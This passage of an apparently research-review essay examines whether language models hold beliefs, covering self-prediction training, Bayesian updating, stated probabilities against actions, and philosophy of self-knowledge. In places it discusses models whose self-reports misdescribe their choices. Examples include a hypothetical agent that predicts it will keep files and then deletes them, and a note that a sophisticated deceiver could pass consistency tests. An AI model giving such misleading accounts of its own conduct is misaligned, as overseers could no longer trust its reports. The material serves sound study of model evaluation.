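In the first part, q asks how the answer would change without some cue, and e is the correct reply, determined by running the original model. This part shrinks as M, the model in training, gives e a higher probability. The second part penalises behavioural drift, measured by how far M's probabilities for the answer y to an ordinary prompt x have moved from the original model's probabilities, p₀. The penalty's strength, λ, was 1 in the main experiments.

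The researchers trained Qwen3-8B separately on three tasks. In one, the cue was a hint on an exam question. In another, the model judged whether someone in a story had behaved badly, and the cue was an instruction presenting the story as a Reddit post. In the third, the cue was the user's stated role, such as a sex-education teacher, which could affect whether the model refused a request. Before training, the model's predictions were right only 14% to 18% of the time, even with examples in the prompt.

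The penalty reduced the drift without eliminating it. After training on exam hints, the model still answered differently from the original in about a fifth of cases, with the hint, without it or both, so some of the training labels were wrong about the trained model. Where the correct descriptions of the two models differed, the trained model's explanation favoured its current behaviour 79% of the time for exam hints, 82% for the Reddit stories and 63% for refusals, even though the labels contained no information about these changes. Guo and colleagues call this introspective coupling.

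To test whether the new behaviour was simply easier to predict, the researchers trained a fresh copy of the original model on correct labels for the changed model's behaviour. The copy predicted that behaviour correctly 78.5% of the time, while the changed model predicted it about 88% of the time, although its own labels were out of date. This is a demanding comparison because the copy was nearly identical to the changed model and had more accurate labels. The copy's explanations also fitted its own behaviour better than they fitted the changed model's, as one would expect if the copy was simulating itself.

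### A shared mechanism

Guo and colleagues looked inside the network for the source of the coupling. They took pairs of exam questions with the same hint, where removing the hint would change the answer to one question but not the other. They copied activations from one run into the other, one layer and token position at a time, and measured how far this moved the model's answer and its explanation. Copies that strongly affected one usually affected the other, with a correlation of 0.89. The correlation was 0.527 in a model trained without the drift penalty and 0.20 in the original model. So the trained model probably uses some of the same computation to answer a question and to predict how its answer would change.

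The evidence is weaker for the counterfactual part of the prediction, the answer the model would give without the hint. The copied activations had smaller effects there, and their effects on the answer and the explanation were correlated only when the activations were copied from a question where the hint mattered into one where it didn't. Guo and colleagues can't explain the asymmetry, though they note that this version of the test is noisier.

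### When the coupling disappears

Without the drift penalty, the model's explanations fitted the original model better than the trained one. Even a weak penalty, with λ at about 0.005, reversed this. The coupling also disappeared when the learning rate was very low, or when the researchers trained only a low-rank adapter (a small add-on to the weights) with a rank of 80 or less. In another experiment, they rewrote the labels at every step so that a chosen share matched the model's current behaviour. The coupling appeared when at least 70% matched, but at 60% or below the model's explanations became inaccurate for both the original and the trained model.

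Guo and colleagues hypothesize that coupling needs labels that stay close to the model's current behaviour. They acknowledge that one result counts against this, because high learning rates made the model drift further, yet its explanations favoured its current behaviour even more strongly. Another result also fits the hypothesis poorly. When they trained Qwen on labels from Llama, which agreed with Qwen's own labels in only 53% of cases, Qwen's explanations still fitted its own current behaviour best, although their accuracy fell from 88% to 69%. The experiment that found the 70% threshold used a learning rate five times higher, so the threshold may not apply elsewhere.

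The coupling extended to behaviour that the explanation labels never covered. The researchers taught a model the answers to nonsense science questions, such as which label belongs to a "sorvian crystal specimen", without training it to explain those answers. It then correctly predicted how removing a hint would affect its answers to these questions 90.5% of the time. A model without the nonsense training did no better than chance. But each model was trained and tested on just one kind of cue, so it is unclear whether coupling would appear with edits as varied as those in the CHIVE pipeline.

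### Reporting the weights behind a choice

To infer a belief from an action, an experimenter also needs to know what the model wants. Plunkett, Reddy and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Interpretability*, tested whether models can report preferences that they have learned only from examples of choices. They trained GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini to choose on behalf of 100 characters, such as Macbeth buying a flat. The options differed in five attributes, and each character had a random weight between −100 and 100 for each attribute. The correct choice was the option with the higher total

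w₁o₁ + w₂o₂ + w₃o₃ + w₄o₄ + w₅o₅,

where each w is a weight and each o is the option's normalised value on that attribute. The training data contained 50 choices per character but never the weights.

A weight summarises many self-predictions. If Macbeth's weight is 80 for ceiling height and 10 for natural light, a higher ceiling should be much more likely to change his choice than a similar improvement in natural light.

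Plunkett and colleagues used 50 new choices per character to estimate the models' actual weights, then asked the models for those weights in separate contexts. The reported weights correlated with the estimated ones at 0.54 for GPT-4o and 0.50 for GPT-4o-mini. The original models' reports correlated with the same weights at only 0.10 and −0.01, so common sense doesn't explain the result. When they also trained the models to report the weights for half the characters, the correlations for the other half rose to 0.74 and 0.75.

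The improvement carried over to 100 new characters whose preferences the models hadn't been trained on. The correlation rose from 0.46 to 0.71 for GPT-4o and from 0.40 to 0.70 for GPT-4o-mini. Common sense is a more plausible alternative explanation here, because an outsider might also guess what a character like Jean Valjean would prefer. Plunkett and colleagues suggest that learning to choose as Macbeth would may also have taught a model to describe Macbeth's preferences, without the model having to examine how it makes the choices. They don't claim that the models were introspecting.

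### Why the studies disagree about privileged access

Part of the disagreement comes from different comparisons. Plunkett and colleagues compared the trained models with the originals, which had never seen the choices, so their experiment can't show whether an equally informed outsider would have done as well. Guo and colleagues mainly compared a model's fit to its current behaviour with its fit to its former behaviour. The findings of Karvonen and colleagues do conflict with those of *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations*. Both studies trained Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B on the same data about each other, but only the latter found an advantage for self-prediction.

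Karvonen and colleagues offer two possible reasons. The first is that the advantage may be fragile, since Binder and colleagues found none for hints with a different pair of models. The second is that varied edits may need more training data. A model would first have to learn its general tendencies, which any other model could learn too, before private information made a difference.

The form of the answer may matter more. When the test uses hints on multiple-choice questions, the model only has to predict a single letter, which suits self-simulation. The CHIVE claims are about how often a feature appears in responses of up to 500 tokens, and self-simulation would hardly help a model predict that.

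The training methods also differed. Karvonen and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B with an adapter of rank 64 and, in the main runs, without a drift penalty. Guo and colleagues found that coupling disappeared under either condition. Karvonen and colleagues also trained one version with a penalty, which kept the model's behaviour almost unchanged but didn't improve its predictions. They don't report combining the penalty with a higher rank, so their method may have left little chance for coupling to develop.

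### What training can reveal about an earlier belief

Suppose the backup agent learns to predict its flips, then predicts that it would keep the files if the log contained an error code from the backup program. This prediction applies to the original agent only if the trained agent still behaves the same way. If training has made the agent more cautious, the prediction could be true of the trained agent but false of the original, whose belief the experimenter wanted to know about. Coupling makes this mismatch more likely because it ties the prediction to the agent's current behaviour.

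The experimenter can solve this by keeping a copy of the original weights. They can then run both the original and trained agents on a sample of new edits and see which one the predictions fit. If the predictions fit the original, the trained agent is a useful model of it, but the evidence for the original agent's belief still comes from the runs.

Training could also produce the belief it seems to reveal. Fine-tuning can change general assumptions in the weights, such as that nightly jobs usually run. Thousands of examples about which facts affect a decision might also lead an agent to consider backups it previously ignored. A flip in the trained agent would then be poor evidence about what the original agent believed.

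Success after training also does not show that the model had this self-knowledge all along. Before training, Qwen may already have had information about how hints affected it and lacked only a way to express it, or it may have learned this from the 12,600 examples. In another task from the same study, where models learned to describe features inside Llama, Llama learned faster than Qwen. With 0.8% of the training data, Llama reached 71% to 89% of its final performance, depending on the measure, compared with 24% to 66% for Qwen. This suggests that Llama was partly learning to express information it already had, but describing an internal feature is a different task from predicting a flip.

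An experimenter who only wants to know which facts the backup agent's decisions depend on may not need to train the agent. In the experiment with varied edits, another model learned just as much from the same record. Training that model instead would leave the agent's behaviour, and whatever beliefs it reflects, unchanged.

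## Checking the belief against probabilities and decisions

If the backup agent believes that the backup ran, that belief should affect more than its choice about the files. The agent should also say that the backup probably succeeded when asked, and lower its estimate of that probability after reading evidence against it.

### Predicting a credence

The test of belief also works with probabilities. The experimenter asks the agent how likely a hypothesis H would be if it learned some evidence E, then supplies E in a fresh context and asks for the probability of H. The two answers should agree. The probability of H given E is

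P(H | E) = P(H and E) / P(E).

Suppose H means that the nightly backup ran, and E means that the monitoring software sent an alert. Over 100 nights, the agent expects the following.

| | Alert | No alert | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Backup ran | 9 | 81 | 90 |
| Backup failed | 6 | 4 | 10 |
| Total | 15 | 85 | 100 |

Before it knows whether there was an alert, the agent's credence in a successful backup is 90%. Alerts come on 15 of every 100 nights, and the backup succeeds on 9 of those 15, so the probability of a successful backup given an alert, P(H | E), is 0.09/0.15, or 60%. If the agent answers 60% in advance but 85% after reading about an alert, either its beliefs are inconsistent or it learned something else from the log.

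In *Fine-Grained Evidence*, Yablo (2026) describes the standard rule for learning E, under which E becomes certain and all probabilities conditional on E stay the same. He argues that a different rule is better when someone learns that E is true and also changes their view of what made it true. If the agent reads in the log that a power cut set off the alert, its estimate should drop well below 60%, even though its earlier answer was sound. The supplied evidence should therefore contain no more detail than the question did.

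The 60% is a conditional probability about backups and alerts. The answer to "What would you answer after reading about an alert?" is a prediction about the model itself, and the correct prediction can differ from 60%. A model that overreacts to alerts, and can predict that it does, could coherently put the conditional probability at 60% and predict that it would say 30%.

### Learning that something happened

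The question also has to be about learning E, because supposing that E had happened can give a different answer. Alerts are evidence of failed backups but don't cause them. An agent that learns of an alert should lower its credence to 60%. If it instead imagines that an engineer had set off an alert last night with a test button, it should stay at 90%, because the alert wouldn't have affected the backup. Only the answer about learning predicts what the agent should say after reading the log, so the question shouldn't begin "if there had been an alert".

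Asking the agent for a probability is also safer than asking whether it accepts the sentence "if there was an alert, the backup ran". Orth, Mondorf and Plank (2026) note that people judge such sentences partly by the conditional probability and partly by whether the "if" clause supports the rest. Someone might reject this sentence because an alert is no reason to expect a successful backup, while still thinking a successful backup is 60% likely.

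### Do models update as Bayes' theorem requires?

An experimenter can also work out what the updated credence should be from a model's other answers, using Bayes' theorem:

P(H | E) = P(E | H) P(H) / P(E).

In the example, this is 0.1 × 0.9/0.15, which is again 60%.

Pal, Kitanovski and colleagues (2025), in *Incoherent Beliefs & Inconsistent Actions in Large Language Models*, showed models part of a patient's record and asked whether the patient had diabetes. The model had to reply T or F, and they used the probability of T as its credence. They then revealed the rest of the record and asked again. They also elicited how likely the new measurements would be with and without diabetes, and used these likelihoods to calculate what the second credence should have been. The mean squared difference between the calculated and actual credences ranged from 0.06 for Llama 3.1 8B to 0.25 for Gemini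 2.5 Flash, or typical gaps of about 24 and 50 percentage points. For every model except GPT-4o, the extra measurements made the credence a worse predictor of the diagnosis.

A forced choice between two letters is a crude way to measure credence, since a model that thinks diabetes 70% likely might answer T almost every time. Imran, Kendiukhov and colleagues (2025), in *Are LLM Belief Updates Consistent with Bayes' Theorem?*, used a measure that depends less on the absolute numbers. They compared pairs of hypotheses, such as that a speaker's favourite author is Shakespeare or that it is Jane Austen. For two hypotheses, Bayes' theorem requires

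log [P(H₁ | E)/P(H₂ | E)] − log [P(H₁)/P(H₂)] = log [P(E | H₁)/P(E | H₂)].

The left side is how far the model's log odds moved, and the right side is how far the evidence should have moved them. The researchers measured each probability in a separate run and calculated the correlation between the two sides. It rose with model size, from 0.48 for the smallest GPT-2 model to 0.74 for a Qwen 2.5 model with about 15 billion parameters. (*Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?* (2026) applies the same measure to beliefs decoded from a model's internal states.)

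However, all the models changed their probabilities too little. The Qwen model's log odds changed about 0.48 times as much as they should have. A backup agent with that tendency would drop from 90% to 79% on learning of the alert, when it should drop to 60%. The models were all base models without fine-tuning. Also, the probability of a phrase such as "reading social observers" depends on its wording as well as on what it implies about the speaker.

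Models can also overreact to advice that contradicts them. *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change of Mind in Large Language Models* (2025) gave a model advice on a question it had already answered, with its first answer hidden. Contradicting advice moved the model's confidence 2.58 times as much as it would have moved an ideal observer's, while supporting advice moved it about 1.1 times as much. Deference to whoever gives the advice could explain much of this difference.

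Neither bias should persist in an agent that updates correctly, because its expected future credence equals its present one. The backup agent expects an alert on 15% of nights and no alert on the other 85%. Its credence would be 60% after an alert and about 95% after no alert. The weighted average is 90%, which is its present credence. *Martingale Score* (2025) uses this fact to test models without measuring P(E | H). If a model's first estimate predicts whether its next one will be higher or lower, its updates don't depend on the evidence alone.

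*Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues, 2024) includes the same equation among ten checks on forecasts of real events. The researchers scored each inconsistency by the profit a trader could guarantee by betting against the forecasts. Across the forecasters they tested, consistency on conditional probabilities correlated with accuracy at over 0.9. But when they corrected a forecaster's answers to satisfy some of the checks, the answers became no more accurate and no more consistent on the other checks, so consistency is probably a sign of good forecasting rather than a cause of it.

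### Separate chats and longer reasoning

The test of belief uses fresh contexts, where models' probabilities are least consistent with each other. Filbry, Melo and Gal (2026), in *From Prompts to Posteriors*, looked for Dutch books, which are sets of bets that look fair to someone with incoherent probabilities but are certain to lose money. For example, someone who gives 60% to one of two exclusive outcomes and 50% to the other would pay 1.10 for a pair of bets that returns exactly 1. When the researchers asked for related probabilities in separate chats, models broke the rules of probability more than half the time in almost every comparison. Within one chat, the rate fell to 10% for Gemini 2.5 Pro and to one scenario in 30 for Gemma 4 31B.

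Repeating each question in separate chats and averaging the answers at least removes the inconsistencies caused by random sampling. Asking everything in one chat doesn't solve the problem, for the same reason that predictions and runs need separate contexts.

Reasoning affects the updates more than the choice of chat does. In one of their tasks, models had to identify a fictional protein from up to six experiments, given the exact probability of every result. Models that answered without reasoning gave the right protein a probability at least 30 percentage points lower than a perfect Bayesian would. With reasoning, recent models came very close to the correct probabilities. In a harder version that required simulation, Gemini 2.5 Pro made up simulation results, but it did well once it could run code.

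The protein task mostly tests arithmetic, because the prompt supplies every probability. A game of twenty questions about animals comes closer to testing belief, because Filbry and colleagues took the likelihoods from the model's own judgements. Reasoning helped all three models that could use it, and Gemma 4 31B stayed mostly consistent for up to ten questions. *What Bayesian Updating Presupposes* (2026) accepts that trained models can approximate Bayesian predictions in controlled tasks, but denies that this explains where their understanding of causes comes from.

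Departing from Bayes' theorem isn't always a mistake. *LLMs are not (consistently) Bayesian* (Chen, Jörke and colleagues, 2026) found that models made nearly Bayesian updates when given evidence in some ways, but seemed to follow a learned rule of thumb when given it in others. The rule of thumb often worked better. If a model is wrong about how likely the evidence is under each hypothesis, an exact calculation will carry that error into its conclusion. In the diabetes experiment, however, the calculated credences usually did better than the stated ones.

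### Equal credences that respond differently

Two agents can also have the same credence and respond differently to the same evidence without either being irrational. Someone with no initial opinion about a coin who has seen k heads in n tosses should estimate the probability of heads on the next toss as (k + 1)/(n + 2). One head in two tosses and 20 heads in 40 both give 50%. One more head should raise the estimate to 60% for someone who has seen two tosses, but only to 51% for someone who has seen 40.

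Li, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Same Answer, Different Future*, measured this resistance to new evidence, which they call the weight of a belief. They gave nine models either a record of tosses or a summary of the counts, followed by 16 new tosses. They then measured how much the final estimate depended on the old proportion of heads (a) and on the new one (S). The weight is

w = 16a/S,

so if the estimate depends twice as much on the old proportion as on the new one, the old evidence is worth 32 tosses.

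A correct observer would give 64 tosses a weight of 64, whether they appeared as a record or a summary. The nine models gave them a weight of between 20 and 53 as a record, and between 9 and 151 as a summary. The largest model, with 397 billion parameters, came no closer to 64 than the smallest. But when a reasoning step first wrote the counts into the context, the same tosses had a weight of 58 to 67 in both forms. Li and colleagues conclude that models hold an answer without the evidence behind it, and work out how much weight to give it from whatever text they reread.

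Changing the format of a log could therefore change how the agent reacts to a new line. An agent that has read 64 separate entries about successful backups may respond to an alert quite differently from one that has read the summary "64 successful backups", even if both started from the same credence. The original and edited prompts should present the old evidence in the same form.

### Bets against a stated probability

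Pal and colleagues also compared the probabilities models state with the bets they make. They asked models for the probability of events on the forecasting site Metaculus, then showed them the market's probabilities and let them bet. A model should bet on an event if its own probability is higher than the market's, and against it if its probability is lower. No model did this more than 79% of the time in any version of the test, and in many versions the GPT-4o models bet against their own stated probabilities most of the time. Most of the models could bet correctly on a fair coin, so they seem to have understood the task.

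Seeing the market's forecast may have changed the models' probabilities. A model that gives 70% and then sees a market forecast of 50% could reasonably move to 55%. It should then bet less, but in the same direction. However, once its probability is close to the market's, small random variations can push it to the other side. Asking for the probability again after showing the market price would test this.

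Whether a model's behaviour conflicts with its beliefs can also depend on how one measures the beliefs. In another experiment, a user told the model that its answer was wrong. A consistent model, which would score 1 on a scale from −1 to 1, should defend its confident answers more often than its doubtful ones. On one set of factual questions, Llama 3.1 8B scored −0.89 when the researchers inferred its confidence from token probabilities, but 0.64 when they inferred it from repeated answers.

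### What a stated probability should carry

*When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another* gives conditions that a stated probability must meet to count as the belief behind a model's decisions. Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026) write p for the stated probability that a patient has some disease, θ for whether the patient has it, and a for the model's action. They don't assume the experimenter knows the model's preferences.

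Their sufficiency condition is that the stated probability contains everything the action reveals about the outcome. In symbols,

a ⊥ θ | p,

which means that once we know p, knowing the action doesn't help to predict θ. Suppose a model gives a probability of 30% to each of 200 patients and diagnoses the disease in 100 of them. If 40 of those 100 have the disease but only 20 of the others do, the model's choices distinguish sicker patients from healthier ones in a way that its stated probability doesn't. The model acted on information that it left out of the number.

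The monotonicity condition is that choices move with the stated probability. If there are only two possible actions, the model should diagnose the disease at least as often when it states a higher probability. With more actions, the condition is that whenever p < p′,

Σ qₐ(p) dₐ ≤ Σ qₐ(p′) dₐ.

Here qₐ(p) is how often the model takes action a when it states probability p, and dₐ is how much better that action is if the patient has the disease than if not. Diagnosing the disease might have a d of 1, postponing the decision 0.5 and ruling the disease out 0. A model will meet the condition if, as p rises, it shifts from ruling the disease out to postponing the decision and then to diagnosing the disease. The experimenter doesn't know how much the model values each outcome, so the test searches for any values of d that would make the model's choices meet the condition.

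A model that stated random numbers and acted at random would satisfy sufficiency, because its actions would carry no information about the patient. When both conditions hold, an agent that sincerely held the stated probabilities and tended to choose what it preferred could have produced the same data, but the real model might not be such an agent. Yamin and colleagues acknowledge that a sophisticated deceiver could pass.

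The researchers tested GPT-5 with high and with minimal reasoning, DeepSeek R1 and Llama 4 Scout on four medical tasks, which covered heart disease, diabetes, fever in children and crying in children. The models stated the probability in one context and made the decision in another. All 16 combinations of model and task failed sufficiency. To measure how badly, the researchers predicted each patient's true condition from the stated probability alone, then from the probability and the decision together. Adding the decision reduced the squared error by 5% to 6% on average for DeepSeek and both versions of GPT-5, and by 15% for Llama.

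They describe the strongest models' failures as small, which is true on average but not for heart disease, where the action reduced the error by 10% for GPT-5 with high reasoning, 18% for GPT-5 with minimal reasoning and 22% for DeepSeek. The results on monotonicity were better. Choices clearly moved with the stated probability in 9 of the 16 combinations, and only one, Llama on fever, clearly violated it.

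The researchers also checked whether each model's probability equalled the weighted average of the probabilities it gave after learning another fact about the patient, as in the calculation with the alert. Models usually failed this check by a wide margin, and those that did well on the decision tests didn't necessarily do well on it. A model can therefore make choices that fit its stated probabilities even when those probabilities are inconsistent with one another.

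Sufficiency is also hard to satisfy when the model's stated probability is noisy. If a model's credence is 34%, but it answers 30% in one run and 40% in another, its actions will contain information about that credence that neither answer does. The model would fail the sufficiency test even if a single credence guided all its actions.

### One number behind sixteen answers

Smolin and Wilder allow for this noise by treating a stated probability as one imperfect measurement of the belief. For each case, they asked a model 16 questions about the same unknown fact, such as whether a patient has kidney disease. One asked for a numerical probability, two asked for a rating or a range, and 13 asked for a decision. They then inferred a single number z between 0 and 1, the supposed degree of belief, from some of the answers and used it to predict the rest. For a yes-or-no decision j, their model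 is

logit P(yes) = αⱼ + βⱼ logit(z), where logit(x) = ln[x/(1 − x)].

The size of β determines how sharply the decision depends on the belief, and α and β together set the degree of belief at which the model is equally likely to say yes or no. Suppose that point is 20%. With a β of 3, a model says yes 83% of the time when z is 30% and only 8% of the time when z is 10%. With a β of 0.5, those rates are 57% and 40%, so the decision is weak evidence about the belief.

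The researchers tested 500 cases in each of their three areas. They measured success by concordance, the share of pairs of cases that the prediction ranks correctly. Guessing would score 0.5, and the most capable models scored about 0.8 to 0.95. Allowing each case two hidden numbers instead of one didn't noticeably improve the predictions. For the best models, the single stated probability had over 90% of the predictive power of all the other answers combined, so an experimenter can often get a good measurement with one question.

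Weaker models failed partly because their choices depended only loosely on any single number. Their choices also changed with how the researchers described the decision. A bet that wins 4 points if an event happens and loses 1 if it doesn't is worth taking when the event is more than 20% likely. The researchers also presented this problem in two other ways, by telling the model to say yes above 20% and by telling it that missing the event counts four times as much as a false alarm. Weaker models switched their answers at different probabilities in the three versions, and often required a higher probability before they would bet. GPT-5.6 Terra, the strongest of the three models whose thresholds the researchers plotted, came closest to the instructed thresholds.

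This could also explain some of the inconsistent bets on Metaculus. A model may have a stable credence and still demand better odds than that credence justifies, as a cautious person would. Its choices would then be consistent with a belief but not with the betting rule the researchers assumed.

High concordance doesn't show that a model responds to the right evidence. A model that judged patients only by their age could give 16 perfectly consistent answers. The behavioural criterion requires a change in what the model observes, but all 16 questions concern an unchanged case. A stronger test would edit one fact in the record, such as a kidney test result, and check whether all the answers move in the direction they should if a single credence had changed.

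### The reason a model gives for its choice

Freedman and Toni (2026), in *Superficial Beliefs in LLM Decision-Making*, tested whether a model can identify what its choices depend on. Models chose between two options, such as two drugs, each rated low, medium or high on four attributes (for drugs, efficacy, adherence, safety and durability). Each option was better than the other on at least one attribute, so every choice involved a trade-off. In the same reply, the model said which attribute had mattered most.

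For each model and subject, the researchers fitted weights to the choices with the formula

logit P(A) = β₀ + β₁d₁ + β₂d₂ + β₃d₃ + β₄d₄,

where each d is the difference between options A and B on one attribute. The attribute whose product βd gives the predicted option the most support is the fitted reason. The weights predicted 80.4% of the models' choices on new problems, and clearly outperformed simple rules such as counting the attributes on which each option was better. But the attribute that the model named matched the fitted reason only 61.0% of the time. In another test, the same model scored how decisive each attribute was in a fresh context, and the top-scoring attribute matched 61.3% of the time.

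The comparison makes the models look worse than they are. The fitted reason always supports the option that the weights predict, but for about a fifth of choices the model picked the other option. In those cases, a model that names an attribute in favour of its actual choice can't match the fitted reason. When the researchers based the fitted reason on the actual choice instead, disagreement was 42% in the quarter of cases where the two leading attributes were most nearly equal, and 11% in the quarter where one stood out most.

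The remaining disagreement matters. In 314 cases where the named and fitted attributes differed, removing the fitted one from the prompt flipped 59.2% of choices, while removing the named one flipped 36.0%. The named attributes weren't arbitrary, since removing them often changed the choice too. When the researchers replaced durability with an irrelevant attribute, such as the symmetry of the packaging, the models named the replacement in at most 0.3% of cases.

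### From a decoded belief to an action

Okcu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *The Belief-Action Gap in Language Model Agents*, looked for the same kind of mismatch between a model's actions and its internal states. They had OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b move through a small text maze, where it had to collect a key and open a door to reach a goal. They used probes on the model's activations to estimate where it took itself to be, whether it had the key and whether the door was open. Separately, they inferred from its moves how much it valued each position.

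The belief-action gap is the expected value that the agent gives up by not taking the best action according to its decoded belief:

R = maxₐ′ E[value of a′] − E[value of the chosen action].

Suppose the probe gives an 80% chance that the agent is in a cell where going left is worth 1 and going right 0, and a 20% chance that it is in a cell where these values are reversed. Going left then has an expected value of 0.8, and going right 0.2. If the agent goes right, the gap between the expected value of the best action and that of the action it took is 0.6.

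The researchers compared actions that they forced before any reasoning with the ones the agent took afterwards.

| Average over 3,194 moves | Before reasoning | After reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Belief-action gap | 0.467 | 0.268 |
| Uncertainty of the decoded belief (entropy) | 1.494 | 2.085 |
| Expected gain from knowing the true state | 0.214 | 0.314 |

After reasoning, the agent's actions fitted the decoded belief better, although that belief had become less definite. On states the probes hadn't seen in training, their accuracy in finding the agent's exact location fell from 34.8% to 13.1%. The activations just before an action may mostly encode the chosen move, leaving less about the location for a probe to find, so the drop doesn't show that the agent became less sure where it was.

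The inferred values are a weak point in the comparison. Before reasoning, they predicted only 29.2% of the agent's moves on held-out data, compared with 25% for random guessing among four directions. Some of the large gap before reasoning may therefore reflect a poor estimate of the agent's goals. After reasoning, they predicted 45.2% of moves, which is better but still far from a full account of those goals.

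Okcu and colleagues also interrupted the reasoning at many points and forced the model to choose. In the median case, the preferred move stopped changing 49% of the way through the reasoning. When a decision also appeared in the text, it nearly always came after that point. This is another reason to edit the backup agent's log early in a run.

In three cases the researchers chose as illustrations, the agent walked into a wall even though, when asked separately, it correctly reported that the way was blocked. An agent can therefore report a fact correctly and still not act on it, but three selected cases can't establish how often this happens.

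### Orderly choices and poor accounts of them

Stated probabilities worked well with strong models, while the reasons models named matched the fitted reasons poorly. These results are compatible because the questions are about different things. The probability that a patient has kidney disease is a fact about the patient, and a model can estimate it with the same assessment it uses to decide whether to test. When asked which attribute mattered most in its own decision, a model can give a plausible answer by considering which attribute ought to matter, without using anything specific to how it chose. The failures at predicting the effects of prompt edits followed a similar pattern.

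Differences between the models may explain part of the contrast. Freedman and Toni used small and mid-sized models, and the answers of such models were also harder to predict from one number. The mismatch is not inevitable, since in their best result, from GPT-5-mini with reasoning on choices about public policy, the weights predicted 89.0% of the model's choices and the attribute it named matched the fitted one 85.2% of the time.

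Where it does occur, an experimenter can conclude less from a bad self-prediction. Suppose the backup agent deletes less often as the evidence of a failed backup grows, and its stated probabilities explain nearly all of the change. When asked what its decision depends on, the agent names the age of the files and predicts that an alert would make no difference. The experimenter can check this by changing the files' ages while keeping everything about the backup the same. If the deletion rate doesn't change, the agent has misdescribed its decision, but its choices and probabilities are still equally strong evidence that it has a belief about the backup.

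## What self-knowledge has to do with belief

The strength of a model's self-prediction as evidence about what it believes depends on how closely self-knowledge and belief are connected. Philosophers have long disputed how close this connection is in people.

### Four combinations

Four hypothetical versions of the backup agent all delete the files in about 90% of runs with the original log and in 97% after reading that the backup ran. They differ in what they do when the log records a failure, and in what they predict they would do.

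| Belief that the backup ran | Self-prediction | Deletes after the failure log | Predicted rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Right | 7% | 10% |
| Yes | Wrong | 7% | 90% |
| No | Right | 95% | 95% |
| No | Wrong | 95% | 5% |

The second agent's decision depends on the backup, but it thinks that only the age of the files matters. The third is like a patient who correctly predicts that her knee will jerk when a doctor taps it, even though the movement expresses no belief. The fourth says it would keep the files and then deletes them, so someone who only asked it what it would do would think it was careful.

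Two of the agents predict themselves correctly but only one of them has the belief, so accuracy doesn't show which agents have it. The content of the prediction is a better guide, since a believer should expect to stop deleting, but it can mislead, as it does with the fourth agent. Accuracy helps indirectly, because if a model's predictions have matched its runs in many similar situations, an experimenter has more reason to trust its prediction about a situation that nobody can run.

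### How little a correct prediction proves

Suppose someone learns that a model predicted its own choice correctly, but not what the choice was. Let B mean that the model has the belief and S that its prediction succeeded. General knowledge of AI assistants is often enough for a correct prediction, so suppose that models with the belief succeed 70% of the time and models without it 60%. Starting from even odds,

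P(B | S) = (0.7 × 0.5) / (0.7 × 0.5 + 0.6 × 0.5) = 0.35/0.65 ≈ 0.54.

A failed prediction would lower the probability to 0.15/0.35, or about 0.43, so neither result should change anyone's mind much. But if 90% of models with the belief show a clear flip in the runs and only 10% of the others do, one clear flip raises the probability from 0.5 to 0.9.

More predictions help, but slowly. A model that gets 70 of 100 predictions right would also reach about 0.9 if the predictions were independent. They probably aren't, because one piece of general knowledge can produce many correct answers.

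A correct self-prediction could count against the belief. An agent that ignores the backup does the same thing whatever the log records, so its behavior is easy to predict. If such agents predict correctly 90% of the time and believers 70%, a correct prediction lowers the probability of belief from 0.5 to about 0.44.

### Answering by looking at the world

These likelihoods are invented, and a theory of self-knowledge might give reasons to choose different ones. One influential theory starts from a remark by the philosopher Gareth Evans in *The Varieties of Reference* (1982). In a passage quoted in *Eyes Directed Outward* (2020), Evans says that if someone asked him whether he thinks there will be a third world war, he would attend to the same facts about the world as he would if asked whether there will be one. Philosophers call this the transparency of belief, because we look through the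 question about the mind to a question about the world.

Alex Byrne turns the remark into an inference in his half of *Self-Knowledge and Transparency* (Byrne and Boyle, 2011):

p, therefore I believe that p.

Anyone who infers "I believe this" from a premise reaches a true conclusion, because nobody can infer anything from a premise without believing it. This holds even though the argument looks hopeless, since most truths are ones that a given person has never considered. Even someone who expects to meet a beautiful stranger because a fortune-teller said so can know in this way that he expects it, although the prediction is false and he has no good reason to accept it. The inference works only in one's own case, because inferring that someone else believes something from the fact that it is true will often lead to error.

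When a model works out which mountain fits and so predicts that it would write "Fuji", it does much the same thing that people do, on Byrne's account, to find out what they believe. If Byrne is right, the objection that the model has only thought about mountains is a weaker reason to call self-simulation cheating.

The defence is weaker for predictions about choices. Byrne considers a similar rule for intentions, "this is the best option, therefore I intend to do it", and rejects it. A listless person may know that he has every reason to go to a dinner party and still not intend to go. The rule also fails when options are equally good. Someone mixing a drink can know that she intends to pour the vodka before the orange juice without thinking that order is better.

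Models seem to make this kind of mistake when they predict flips. In the arithmetic problem about Grace and Alex, GPT-5.5 and Gemini correctly worked out that they should ignore a misleading note and predicted that they would, but then they followed it.

Brie Gertler argues in *Self-Knowledge and the Transparency of Belief* that transparency doesn't explain privileged access even to our own beliefs. Part of the difficulty is that someone who investigates a question to find out what she already believes might change her mind in the process. Often, though, she doesn't need to investigate. Byrne can tell that he believes Obama was born in Hawaii by recalling the fact. A model in a fresh context can likewise recall facts stored in its weights, but it can't recall what another instance concluded about last night's backup, so any answer it gives about the backup has to come from a new investigation.

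### Knowing oneself as one knows others

Other philosophers doubt that people have any special way of knowing most of their own beliefs. Gilbert Ryle argued in *The Concept of Mind* (1949) that people learn about themselves much as they learn about others, by noticing what they say and do. They know themselves better mainly because they are always present to observe themselves. Peter Carruthers defends a modern version of this view. As Singh and colleagues summarise it, people attribute beliefs to themselves through the same inferential processes that they use for everyone else.

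If this is right, a model that predicts itself no better than an outsider does is in roughly the same position as a person, and the result is not evidence that it lacks beliefs. A model has less to go on than Ryle's self-observer, because it starts each context with no memory of its earlier runs. Blandfort and Pawar gave models a record of those runs, but it helped only a little, and another model's record helped as much, so the models had little success as observers of themselves.

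However, inference from observed behaviour doesn't explain all of a model's self-knowledge. Lederman and Mahowald cite an experiment by Betley and colleagues in which models fine-tuned to make risk-seeking decisions could describe that tendency when asked, without first being shown examples of their own risky choices. The fine-tuning had apparently changed how the models described themselves as well as how they behaved.

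### What people get wrong about themselves

The best-known evidence for the inferential view comes from *Telling More Than We Can Know* (Nisbett and Wilson, 1977). In one study, 52 passers-by judged which of four identical pairs of nylon stockings was the best quality. They chose the rightmost pair almost four times as often as the leftmost. Nobody mentioned position as a reason, and nearly everyone denied its influence when asked.

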